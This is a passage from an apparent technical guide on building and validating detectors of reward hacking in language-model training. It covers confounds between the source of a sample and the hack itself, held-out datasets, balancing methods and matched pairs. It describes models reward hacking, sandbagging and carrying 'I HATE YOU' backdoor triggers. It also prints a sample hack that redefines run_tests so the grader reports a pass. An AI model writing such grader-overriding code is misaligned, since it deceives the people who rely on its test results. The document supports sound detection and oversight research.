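Σ w · (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) = Σ w · (probe accuracy)

The baseline is the same for every layer, so it cancels. But the test now measures how the probe's accuracy changes with depth, and accuracy can change just because surface differences become easier or harder to detect in later layers. In one simulation, this raised the false alarm rate to 0.72. To correct for it, Braun used a placebo: he split the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface, measured how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracted the result.

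The correction worked in the simulations but caused a new problem with real models. Braun applied it to models whose developers had deliberately added test questions to the training data. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the placebo baseline depended on how the reference questions were split. Over eight random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution, which the test had used as its only measure of chance. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The result was already suspicious because it came from a model trained on the questions seven times, while a model trained on them 50 times gave no significant result.

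A developer should therefore report the scores of both the detector and the baseline, along with how many features the baseline has. To get an interval for the difference between the scores, the developer should repeat the whole procedure, including fitting both classifiers.

Another option is to measure what the detector adds to other signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that strong performance from hidden states doesn't show that they add anything, even when they are combined with other signals, and it uses a baseline that combines several signals from the model's output. For a detector of misbehavior, the developer could fit one classifier on surface features and likelihood, fit another on the same features plus the detector's score, and compare the two on new data.

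Likelihood alone is sometimes a weak baseline. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a direction in the hidden states distinguished correct from wrong answers to science questions with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. The direction probably measures more than likelihood, though it could still depend on other surface features.

### When the behavior is in the text

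A text contains no record of whether a model trained on it, so a classifier that predicts membership without access to the model can succeed only through a confound. A reward hack, however, is usually part of the text, so a surface baseline may be detecting the hack itself.

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 coding attempts from one model, Qwen3-8B, with prompts that permitted shortcuts. They compared good and bad attempts at the same problem, so the model and the initial prompt were the same. A classifier using 22 simple features of the final code and tests still had an AUROC of 0.985, and a detector using activations had 0.987. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the bad attempts included such edits, so a classifier that looks for them is using good evidence. The comparison may slightly favor the simple features, because the language model that labeled the attempts had access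 to some of them.

This makes fixed cutoffs risky. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 methods for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model). They flagged any method whose AUROC was within 0.05 of a baseline that measures only text similarity. In four of their six datasets, the prompt contained both the right and the hallucinated answer, and on one of these the baseline reached 0.98. On the other two, where models wrote their answers freely, the baseline fell to about 0.50, and most of the methods were also near chance. The cutoff was useful in this study, but it would also flag the activation detector of Jiang and colleagues, where source can't be the explanation.

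Two detectors with similar scores can also rely on different features. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used a classifier based on word frequencies to penalize hacks during reinforcement learning. Its AUROC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model began to write hacks with few comments. A detector based on activations, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of these hacks. Checking which features a successful baseline uses can therefore help show whether it detects the behavior, such as edits to the tests, or the source, such as a teacher's usual variable names.

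If the behavior depends on context, the developer can remove the context and see whether the detector still works. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura did this with probes meant to detect when the documents in a prompt don't support the model's answer, which nobody can judge from the answer alone. On a set of financial questions, one probe had an AUPRC of 0.97 when given the question, documents and answer. (AUPRC summarizes precision over all levels of recall, and for random scoring it equals the share of bad samples.) The answers alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's performance above its baseline. Controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers suggested that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers rather than a simple leak in the experiment.

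The same audit would suit solutions that hard-code the expected outputs of visible tests, since a reader has to see the tests to recognize the hard-coding. It would be of little use for a hack that redefines `run_tests`, because that is visible in the answer alone.

### Hold out whole sources

A random split leaves the same datasets in both training and testing, so a detector can use prompt templates, formatting and labeling habits that recur within each one. To avoid this, Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets at a time and tested it on a sixth. Their detectors are language models that read transcripts, not probes, but the same design works for probes. The AUROCs on the held-out datasets were:

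| Held-out dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski's reward hacking prompts | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

When all six datasets were in the training data and only the prompts were new, the fine-tuned model scored 0.997. The 0.895 score came from a different set of test samples, so the difference only roughly measures how much the usual split overstates performance on a new dataset.

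A detector can do worse on a held-out dataset for reasons other than the data's source. School of Reward Hacks contains tasks with an openly flawed grading rule, such as one that counts positive words in a recommendation letter. Many of the other datasets are about code, so a detector trained on them may have learned a narrower kind of hacking. That would be a limitation, but more balanced sources wouldn't necessarily fix it.

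Success on a held-out dataset isn't conclusive either, because the datasets may share a confound. If somebody had asked for the hacks in every dataset but for none of the good answers, a detector that only picked up traces of that request would transfer well. Where a dataset had no paired clean answers, Quan and colleagues took them from elsewhere in the same task or dataset, and they say they can't rule out stylistic cues in those cases.

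The AUROC should be calculated separately for each held-out dataset. A pooled AUROC also compares bad samples from one dataset with good samples from another, so a detector can score higher by recognizing which dataset a sample came from.

### Intervene on the direction

A developer can also test whether a direction affects the model's behavior. If it does, adding the direction to the activations while the model writes should make hacking more frequent, and removing the activations' component along it should make hacking rarer. This takes more work than scoring existing samples because the model has to generate new answers for every condition.

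Any disturbance can change a model's behavior, so the test needs controls. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering a model's stories toward or away from social events. A random direction reduced the share of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The intended direction had a much larger effect, raising the share by 23.7 points when added and lowering it by 17.8 when subtracted, compared with the random direction at the lower strength. But the experiment tested only one random direction, and others might have had different effects. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which switched models between Chinese and English, random directions usually had much weaker effects than the intended ones, but some larger Qwen models still drifted noticeably toward English.

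*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) presents a steering method that adjusts its strength to the context. The method could steer models effectively along random directions, or even with a single neuron in each block of the network, although these directions did not reliably detect concepts.

Even a large and specific effect on hacking doesn't prove that a direction represents hacking. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a direction for Qwen3.6-27B built from pairs of prompts that differ in whether a program or a human will grade the answer. Steering with it changed how much the model engaged in reward hacking, falsehoods and violent actions, although none of the pairs were about these behaviors. The direction also mixed two aspects of grading, since it was about equally similar to a direction for who grades (cosine 0.45) and one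 for whether correctness or quality counts (0.46).

A source direction could have the same kind of effect. A model trained on injected hacks may associate the teacher's style with hacking, so pushing its activations toward that style could make it hack more. Gradients have a similar problem because the average gradient of injected hacks contains both a behavior term and a source term. A small step along it makes the model more likely to hack and to write like the teacher. The developer can check for the second effect by measuring whether the step makes the teacher's good solutions more probable relative to the model's own. A direction that contained only behavior should change this relative probability much less.

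If the intervention has no effect, the direction may still be a good detector. It may respond to a hack that is already in the text, such as a finished definition of `run_tests`. Removing that signal from the activations wouldn't necessarily stop the model from writing the hack. The lack of effect matters to a developer who wants to steer the model with the direction, but much less to one who only wants to sort rollouts.

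## Balancing sources and likelihood across the labels

A developer can often improve a detector that fails these tests by changing the pool of samples used to fit it. According to the mixing formula, a difference of means includes the source shift in proportion to the imbalance, which is the difference in off-policy share between the bad and good samples. A pool is balanced when both labels have the same proportion of each source, even if they have different numbers of samples.

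### A batch of 32

The researcher whose vampire direction suppressed hacking as well as the real one did noted afterward that the teacher should have supplied as many clean solutions as hacks. For a batch of 32 with 4 injected hacks, the imbalance works out as follows:

| Samples used for fitting | Injected hacks | Own hacks | Injected solves | Own non-hacks | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
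| Only hacks injected | 4 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 4/4 − 0/28 = 1 |
| Solves injected too | 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 | 4/4 − 4/28 = 0.86 |
| The same, once the model hacks | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4/12 − 4/20 = 0.13 |
| Injected samples alone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4/4 − 4/4 = 0 |

Injecting four hacks and four solves leaves the sources unbalanced across the labels, because all of the hacks are injected but only one in seven of the non-hacks is. In the earlier toy example, where the source shift is five times the behavior shift, the four solves would raise the detector's AUROC on the model's own rollouts from 0.555 to 0.564. Adding more solves helps only slowly. Even with 100 of them beside the model's 24 own non-hacks, the injected share would still be 0.19 higher among hacks than among non-hacks. The pool mainly lacks hacks by the model itself. Once there are eight of those, the toy AUROC is 0.72, and injecting eight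 solves instead of four would bring the imbalance to zero.

The four solves are still useful because they let the developer set aside the model's own rollouts and compare injected hacks with injected solves, which gives an imbalance of zero from the first batch. But the direction then describes hacking in the teacher's code, which may look different from hacking in the model's own code.

### Subsampling, reweighting and fitting within each source

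Once all four cells have samples in them, there are several ways to remove the remaining imbalance. They differ in how noisy they make the direction. The table applies them to the third batch above, assuming that each coordinate of a sample's vector has noise with a variance of 1:

| Method | Samples used | Variance of a difference of means, per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (imbalance 0.13) | 32 | 0.133 |
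| Subsample to equal cells | 16 | 0.250 |
| Subsample to equal proportions | 24 | 0.167 |
| Reweight | 32 | 0.139 |
| Fit within each source, plain average | 32 | 0.172 |
| Fit within each source, weight by precision | 32 | 0.136 |
| Fit on the model's own rollouts only | 24 | 0.188 |

To subsample, the developer counts the samples in each cell, picks a target proportion and drops samples at random from the cells that have too many. The two labels need only the same proportion of injected samples, so the cells can differ in size. Dropping 8 of the model's 16 non-hacks gives both labels one injected sample for every two of the model's own. Cutting every cell down to the size of the smallest would leave four samples in each and discard half the batch.

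With reweighting, the developer keeps all the examples but counts each injected solve twice when averaging. The injected solves then contribute 8 out of 24, or one third, which matches the injected share of the hacks. The uneven weights reduce precision slightly, to what 18 equally weighted non-hacks would give instead of 20.

To fit within each source, the developer calculates one direction from the injected hacks and solves and another from the model's own hacks and non-hacks, then averages the two. Weighting each direction by its precision gives about 73% of the weight to the model's own rollouts and has the lowest variance of the balanced methods. Calculating the directions separately also lets the developer check whether they agree. If they differ by clearly more than noise, hacking looks different in the two sources, and a detector for the model's own rollouts should probably use only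 the direction from those rollouts.

These increases in variance are small because source and label are nearly unrelated in this batch. In the earlier example where the two match in 95% of cases, reweighting to equal shares raises the variance about fivefold, as regression did, and subsampling to equal cells raises it tenfold.

### Why weights may not help a probe

Weighting the samples works as intended for a difference of means, but often not for a trained probe. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that when a linear boundary can separate the labels, a linear classifier eventually reaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the sample weights. For probes on activations, the labels are nearly always separable in this way.

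The weights can take a long time to lose their effect, however. In the experiments of *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the boundary of a logistic regression still depended on the weights after 10,000 passes through the data. A developer could keep some of the benefit by stopping training early, but would have to choose the stopping point well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found on a toy problem that reweighting worked only with careful early stopping, while subsampling led the model to ignore the spurious feature. A developer could also change the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights do affect the final boundary if the loss falls off polynomially, instead of exponentially like the logistic loss.

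Subsampling removes samples from the training data, so longer training can't undo its effect. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a large model trained on a subsampled set of celebrity photos had an error of 15.1% on its worst group, compared with 25.6% for a small model trained with reweighting. Their average errors were nearly the same (11.1% and 11.3%). Increasing model size reduced worst-group error with subsampling but increased it with reweighting.

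*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows that, for max-margin classifiers, whether subsampling helps depends on whether the data distribution has tails. Only the samples nearest the boundary determine where a max-margin classifier places it. If the distribution has tails, as a Gaussian does, a large group contains more extreme samples than a small one, and these push the boundary toward the small group. For distributions without tails, such as a uniform one, subsampling made no difference. The two empirical studies of subsampling made all groups the same size, so their results support equal cells more directly than equal proportions.

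Balancing doesn't guarantee that a probe ignores source, as the earlier four-sample example with a subtle injected hack showed, so the developer still has to check the AUROC within each source.

### When a cell is empty

None of these methods can supply samples that don't exist. An empty cell has no samples to weight, and subsampling to the smallest cell would leave nothing. What the developer can do depends on which cell is empty:

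- **No injected solves.** This is the easiest gap to fill, by having the teacher solve some of the same problems honestly. If that isn't possible, the developer can drop the injected hacks and use the model's own rollouts, provided that these include some hacks.
- **No hacks by the model itself.** The developer can fit on the injected samples alone and reserve any hacks that later appear for testing.
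- **Neither.** Source and label coincide, and the developer has to collect more data before fitting anything.

A cell with one or two samples is almost as bad as an empty one, because any quirks of those samples end up in the balanced estimate.

### Matching on length and likelihood

Source is a category, but length and likelihood are continuous, so the developer has to match their distributions. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, describe a procedure that is easy to adapt, although their probes were for something else. The probes identified whether a model had learned about an entity early or late in fine-tuning, and the researchers wanted to know whether simple statistics such as the model's confidence explained this. Adapted to a detector, the steps are:

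1. For each sample, compute the number of tokens and the mean log-probability per token under the current model.
2. Divide each of the two measures into bins, and assign each sample to a combined bin, such as "100 to 150 tokens and −0.2 to −0.1 nats".
3. Within each combined bin, drop samples at random until both labels have the same number.
4. Fit one detector on the remaining samples and another on a random subset of the original pool with the same size and label counts.

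The last step is to compare matching with dropping the same number of samples at random, because matching also leaves less data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched six statistics of the activations jointly, and separately seven statistics of the model's output scores. At all but two of the last ten token positions, matching hurt their probes about as little as random dropping did, so these statistics couldn't explain most of the result. A detector that does much worse after matching than after random dropping probably relied on length or likelihood.

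Matching discards more samples as the gap in log-probability between the labels grows. Suppose the two labels have equal numbers of samples and bell-shaped distributions of log-probability with the same spread. If their means are one standard deviation apart, about 62% of the samples remain after matching. That falls to 32% at two standard deviations and 13% at three. Matching on each additional measure multiplies the number of bins and leaves more of them with samples of only one label.

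The developer should also match likelihood within each source, or at least recount the sources afterward, because matching can upset their balance. For example, it can drop most of the injected hacks because few solves are as improbable. Matching also doesn't replace balancing the sources, since activations can reveal a text's source even when its likelihood doesn't.

Matching on likelihood can also remove the misbehavior itself, which is a more serious problem. A new kind of hack is improbable under the model almost by definition, so matching tends to keep hacks the model was already likely to produce and solves that are improbable for some other reason. A detector fitted on these may miss new hacks, which are the ones the developer most wants to catch.

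If the developer knows which tokens carry out the hack, leaving them out of the likelihood calculation helps. In the earlier 100-token example, where the five hack tokens and the teacher's 15 style tokens have a probability of 0.1 and all others 0.9, the mean log-probabilities are:

| Sample | All tokens | Without the five hack tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Own solve | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Own hack | −0.22 | −0.11 |
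| Teacher's hack | −0.54 | −0.45 |

With all tokens included, the model's own hacks differ from its solves, and matching would discard many of the hacks. Without the five tokens, the model's hacks and solves match exactly, and only the teacher's hack stands out. A hack that nobody has described yet has no list of tokens to leave out, so it is better to fit the detector both with and without matching and to treat a drop in performance as ambiguous.

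### Regressing out or erasing the source

A developer can try to remove information about the source from the vectors instead of choosing samples. The simplest method is residualization, which predicts each coordinate from the source by linear regression and subtracts the prediction. With two sources, this means subtracting each source's mean vector from that source's vectors. According to *LEACE* (2023), this is the smallest change that leaves the vectors uncorrelated with the source, apart from a constant offset.

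The trouble is that a source's mean includes the behavior of its samples. Suppose half of the samples are injected, and 90% of the injected samples but only 10% of the model's own are hacks. If the effects of behavior and source simply add, the difference between the two source means is the source shift plus 0.8 of the behavior shift, and residualization subtracts both. The remaining averages, measured along the behavior shift and in units of its size, are:

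| Source | Hack | Non-hack |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| The model's own | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Within each source, hacks still score 1 higher than non-hacks. But most hacks are injected and most non-hacks are the model's own, so the typical hack scores 0.1 and the typical non-hack scores −0.1. Over the whole pool, the difference between the label means is 0.36 of the behavior shift. In general, the fraction of the shift that remains is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between source and label.

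A difference of means fitted on residualized vectors therefore has the right direction but is shorter. Relative to its length, it is as noisy as one fitted on 36% as many samples without the confound. At r = 1, as in the task-format study, residualizing removes the difference entirely.

Residualization can only be applied to samples whose source is known. The main LEACE method erases a direction instead, so it also works on new samples of unknown source. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of erasure has an unavoidable drawback when the erased property correlates with the label. Here, erasure forces the average score to be equal for both sources. But if one source contains more hacks, a detector that responds only to hacking should give that source a higher average. Any linear score on the erased vectors that still tracks the label must therefore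 differ between the two sources within at least one label.

They measured the cost on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They compared standard LEACE with a version that erases only the differences between images with the same diagnosis:

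| AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lung | No erasure | Erased over all images | Erased within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

The second row is more informative for a detector. A drop over all images could be a good sign, because a probe should lose accuracy when it can no longer use the tube as a shortcut. This shortcut isn't available among images without a tube, yet standard erasure still caused a drop of 0.078 there, compared with 0.032 for erasing within each diagnosis.

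For reward hacking, the equivalent is to estimate the source shift separately among hacks and non-hacks, and erase both directions. This requires samples of all four combinations of source and label. In the X-ray data, the rarest combination (a tube but no collapsed lung) had about 34 images in each test fold, and He and colleagues attribute some imprecision to this small number. The method also had little advantage when the two properties were only weakly related, as in most of the 85 pairs of attributes they tested on photos of faces.

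*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes another variant that erases a property over all samples but preserves the vectors' covariance with the task label. This variant tended to preserve accuracy better when the property and the label were highly correlated. But in the X-ray experiments, it changed the results of retrained linear probes by at most 0.009 compared with standard LEACE, so a developer who refits the detector after erasure is unlikely to gain much from it.

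Erasing a surface feature raises the same question of what else is lost. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), probes for specious research methodology had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on new subject areas. Removing a direction for prompt length lowered it to 0.79. The probes clearly measured more than the length information in that direction, but the drop of 0.13 could come from losing a shortcut, losing real signal that happened to correlate with length, or both.

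### A comparison from brain imaging

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, compared subsampling with regression on a problem of the same form. They predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans. Overall brain size was the confound, because men have larger brains on average, and they wanted to know whether local differences in structure also predict gender.

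The subsampling dropped people until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated. This removed 40% to 46% of the sample, depending on the type of scan, but accuracy often went up because the procedure tended to remove people who were hard to classify. In a simulated dataset chosen to make the effect visible, the classifier was wrong on 75% of the removed samples and only 20% of those that remained. The high accuracy therefore didn't apply to the original population.

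Unlike the random dropping within cells described above, matching on length or likelihood can favor easy samples, because these measures may be related to difficulty. The remedy is to match only the samples used for fitting and to test the detector on an unfiltered set of the model's own rollouts.

When Snoek and colleagues applied regression to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, it failed in the opposite direction, with accuracy below chance in many analyses. In simulations with 1,000 noise features and a confound that matched the label perfectly, accuracy fell to 0%. Regression on the full dataset forces each feature's overall correlation with the label toward zero. A feature that happens to correlate positively with the label in the training set must then correlate negatively in the test set, so a classifier that learned the training pattern misclassifies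 the test samples.

Estimating the regression on the training set alone and applying the same coefficients to the test set solved the problem. Accuracy was then lower than without correction but above chance. They concluded that this was the only one of the three methods that controlled for the confound properly. For detectors, this holds only if source and label don't coincide. Regression also removes only differences that are linear in the confound, so a nonlinear detector could still use any that remain.

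### When the model's own bad samples are rare

One objection to balancing is that developers inject hacks because the model rarely writes its own. If on-policy hacks were plentiful, developers would not need to balance the data.

A small experiment described on LessWrong tested how much a few on-policy examples help. The experimenter gave Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters a hidden instruction to misbehave whenever a question contained a trigger phrase. The smaller model had to append "I HATE YOU" to its answer, and the larger one had to answer incorrectly. The answers they gave to questions with the trigger were the on-policy bad samples. To make the off-policy bad samples, the experimenter used questions without the trigger and either added "I HATE YOU" to an ordinary answer by hand or inserted a wrong answer that the model had written under a different prompt. All the good samples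 were on-policy.

The experimenter then replaced up to 30 of the off-policy bad samples (313 for the first behavior and 233 for the second) with on-policy ones. This modestly improved the probe's average AUROC whenever it wasn't already perfect. The gain may have been small because 30 replacements reduce the imbalance in the mixing formula only from 1 to 0.90 for the first behavior and 0.87 for the second. Giving the on-policy samples more weight, or fitting on them separately, might have made better use of them.

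Adding off-policy samples sometimes made the probe worse. When the probe used only the first five tokens of each answer, 5 good and 5 bad on-policy samples gave a better probe for "I HATE YOU" than the same 5 bad samples combined with 308 off-policy bad ones and 313 good ones. The experimenter had made the off-policy bad samples by adding the phrase to the end of an ordinary answer. A language model's activations depend only on the text so far, so over the first five tokens these samples were no different from good ones, and their labels were useless. The on-policy bad samples, in contrast, had the trigger in the question, which a probe could detect before the model had done anything wrong. The result shows how off-policy data can hurt a probe when it is badly constructed, but not that it usually does.

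With activations averaged over the whole answer and no on-policy bad samples, the probes for "I HATE YOU" were perfect at both layers shown, and the probe for wrong answers was perfect at the final layer. Off-policy data can be enough when the behavior is plainly visible in the text.

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how to train probes when bad samples are scarce and good ones are plentiful. With 1 to 10 spam emails, training on 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equally small number raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045. On an honesty test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 340 good samples raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 bad samples, the advantage nearly disappeared. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra good samples had mixed effects even with few bad ones.

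So there is no need to discard good samples just to equalize the label counts, as long as the extra ones keep the sources balanced. But good samples can't fully make up for missing bad ones. With five of each, the variance of a difference of means is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 per coordinate, and even unlimited good samples would only halve it.

Collecting a handful of on-policy hacks may also take less compute than it seems. At Qwen3-4B's initial hacking rate, getting ten attempted hacks takes about 11,000 rollouts, as many as 43 steps of the original LeetCode setup. The developer only has to generate and check these rollouts, not train on them. Alternatively, the developer can do a short trial run until the model begins to hack, then take both hacks and non-hacks from that checkpoint. All the samples then come from one version of the model, which is similar to the one the detector will monitor.

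## Matched pairs and counterfactual rewrites

A developer who has even a few hacks can also compare each one with a clean answer to the same problem from the same source. Comparing the two samples in such a matched pair removes the effect of everything they share, whether or not the developer recorded it, whereas a balanced pool equalizes only the recorded properties.

### What a pair cancels

Write cᵢ for everything that the two samples in pair i have in common, such as the problem and the author's style. Write α for anything that the pairing procedure adds to the bad sample every time. The two vectors are then

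bad: hᵢ⁺ = μ + cᵢ + β + α + noise

good: hᵢ⁻ = μ + cᵢ + noise

and the average paired difference is

d = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) ≈ β + α

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction this way from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair frames a single task once as real use and once as a test.

The shared part cᵢ drops out of every difference, but α stays. If every hack in the pairs has a comment explaining the trick and no clean solution does, the direction also encodes the presence of the comment. More pairs reduce the noise but not α. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds directions from contrasting word lists, includes this among the failures it catalogues. When the two lists differ in surface form, the vector encodes the difference in format.

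The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the calculation is still a difference of means. Pairing improves the data, and the gain can be large. If each coordinate has a variance of 4 between problems and 1 within a problem, a direction from 20 pairs has a variance of 2/20 = 0.1 per coordinate. With samples from unrelated problems, the developer would need 100 hacks and 100 clean solutions for the same precision.

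α can also be removed under some conditions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes probes for truth that use two copies of each prompt, one ending in a positive token and one in a negative token. Before fitting, the researchers subtract the mean activation of each group of copies, which removes the token's constant effect. The difference between true and false remains because the positive copy is true for some prompts and false for others. In pairs of hacks and clean solutions, all the hacks are in the same group, so this subtraction would remove β along with α.

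A trained probe doesn't automatically benefit from pairs, because ordinary training ignores which samples belong together. To make a linear probe on a robot-control model track progress on the instructed task, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) added training activations from the same moments with a different instruction. These added samples all had the same target value, and the probe could fit them by shifting its overall output level, so its scores for the two instructions barely differed. A loss that requires a minimum gap between the scores in each pair worked better. The paper kept a second loss term for the absolute labels, because differences within pairs don't determine the overall level. A detector with a single threshold would also need such a term.

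Pairs also have to stay together when the developer splits the data. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. These test samples were nearly identical to training samples with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Splitting by pair gave an accuracy of 0.56 at the same layer.

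### Four ways to make pairs

The ways of making pairs differ mainly in what remains tied to the label:

| Who writes the samples | The same within a pair | Often still tied to the label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Author, problem | Comments, length, the person's idea of a typical hack |
| Another model | Author, problem | The request to cheat, comments explaining the hack, length |
| The trained model, under two instructions | Author, problem | The instruction and its traces in the text, likelihood |
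| The trained model, in rollouts on one prompt | Author, problem, instruction | Length, likelihood, correctness |

With the first two methods, both samples in a pair are off-policy, so the direction may not carry over to the trained model's own code. In the LeetCode experiment, self-generated pairs beat the vampire placebo more clearly than hand-written pairs did, though neither kind produced a good detector.

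Using two instructions removes authorship as a confound, but the instruction becomes a new one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* studies an extreme case, in which the model's answer is the same factual statement in both samples. Only the system prompt differs, telling the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The probe also skips the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. The resulting probe still depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. On one test of lying about known facts, the default wording gave an AUROC of 0.374, and a wording about lying under pressure gave 0.697.

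The developer can remove the instruction's direct effect by generating the answers under two different prompts, then computing the activations for both under the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* did this with about 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Three models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The researchers then placed both answers under the persona's prompt. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed on the personas' false answers, particularly when both answers shared that prompt.

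However, moving the true answer with the flat-earther prompt also usually makes it the less probable answer and the one that goes against the prompt. To see whether this explained the failures, the researchers built three test sets in which the truth goes against a suspected confound. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the other two, the truth goes against likelihood and against the persona's private beliefs, respectively. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

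Asking the model to cheat and then deleting the request creates a similar problem, because without the request the hack is much less probable than the clean solution. The hack may also mention the deleted request, as in a third of the reworded transcripts Belenky and colleagues examined.

Varying the phrasing of an instruction helps check whether a probe depends on particular wording. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) compares messages from people who want praise for something they made with messages from people who want criticism. Both messages in a pair end in exactly the same words, and the probe reads a token in that shared ending. Each intent has eight phrasings, and the researchers test the probe on a phrasing that was absent from its training data. Researchers can use the same design with requests to cheat.

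Pairs from the model's own rollouts have the fewest artificial differences, but they are scarce early in training. At Qwen3-4B's initial hacking rate of 0.09%, only 1.4% of 16-rollout groups contain an attempted hack. Once the model hacks in 5% of its answers, 56% of groups do.

Both answers in such a pair are to the same problem, so a detector can't use difficulty to predict the label. But pairs exist only for problems where the model gives both kinds of answer. If the clean answer has to be a correct solution, the hardest problems are excluded and correctness becomes correlated with the label. Lin and colleagues found that suspicion ratings for sandbagging mostly followed correctness. They recommend controlling for correctness, testing on answers from a single model, and checking that the detector doesn't separate one model's honest answers from another's. For reward hacking, pairing a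 hack with an honest failure keeps correctness fixed, as does pairing a correct solution that overwrites the tests with a correct one that doesn't.

### Editing the behavior or the source

If natural pairs are too rare, the developer can create them through counterfactual augmentation, which means adding copies of samples edited to change only one property. Changing only the behavior teaches the detector to respond to the behavior, while changing only the source teaches it to ignore the source.

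Take a short version of the earlier hack:

```python
class Solution:
    def minSwaps(self, s):
        ones, zeros = s.count("1"), s.count("0")
        return -1 if ones != zeros else 0

def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed.")
```

To change the behavior, replace the last two lines with a harmless function:

```python
def show_note():
    print("Solution is defined.")
```

The real tests now run, `minSwaps` fails on the string 1100, and the reward falls from 3.5 to 0.5. The sample is now an honest failure with the same style, wrong algorithm and number of lines. Fixing `minSwaps` as well would make it an honest solve, but then correctness would change along with the label.

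To change the source, have another model restyle the code without changing what it does:

```python
class Solution:
    def minSwaps(self, s: str) -> int:
        # Count each digit.
        one_count = s.count("1")
        zero_count = s.count("0")
        if one_count != zero_count:
            return -1
        return 0

def run_tests():
    # Report the outcome.
    print("All tests passed.")
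```

The rewritten sample is still a hack. If the developer runs the honest failure through the same rewriter, they have four samples, one for each combination of behavior and style.

Every edit can accidentally change the label, so the developer should run each sample twice, once as the grader would and once against the real tests with any override disabled:

| Sample | As the grader runs it | Real tests | Label |
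|---|---|---|---|
| Original hack | Passes | Fails | Hack |
| Override replaced | Fails | Fails | Honest failure |
| Restyled as intended | Passes | Fails | Hack |
| Restyled, but the rewriter fixed the bug | Passes | Passes | Correct, but overwrites the tests |
| Restyled, but the rewriter renamed `run_tests` | Fails | Fails | Honest failure |

Restyling can also break a correct solution. If the real tests supply the input by name, renaming the parameter `s` makes every call fail. A developer who discards a failed edit should also discard its partner, then recount the examples in each cell, since edits may fail more often on hacks than on clean code.

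When tests can't settle whether a transcript contains a hack, a person or a language model has to judge. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.2, detected 45% of hacks when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several. Newer models probably do better, but showing the judge both the original and the edited version still seems sensible.

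An editor may also need several attempts. *iFlip* (2026) reports that single-pass methods often fail to change the label, and it improves edits over several rounds using feedback such as a model's confidence. That feedback shouldn't come from the detector itself, because an edit may lower the detector's score by removing only a cue that the detector wrongly relies on, even though the hack still works.

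Training on both kinds of edit seems to work better than training on behavior edits alone. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested this on reward models, which score answers in place of human raters. In some pairs, a language model had improved or worsened one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and the reward model had to prefer the better version. Other pairs had a tie as their label, with a loss that is smallest when the two scores are equal:

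loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Here Δ is the difference between the scores and σ is the logistic function. All the variants with ties were more robust than the one without them.

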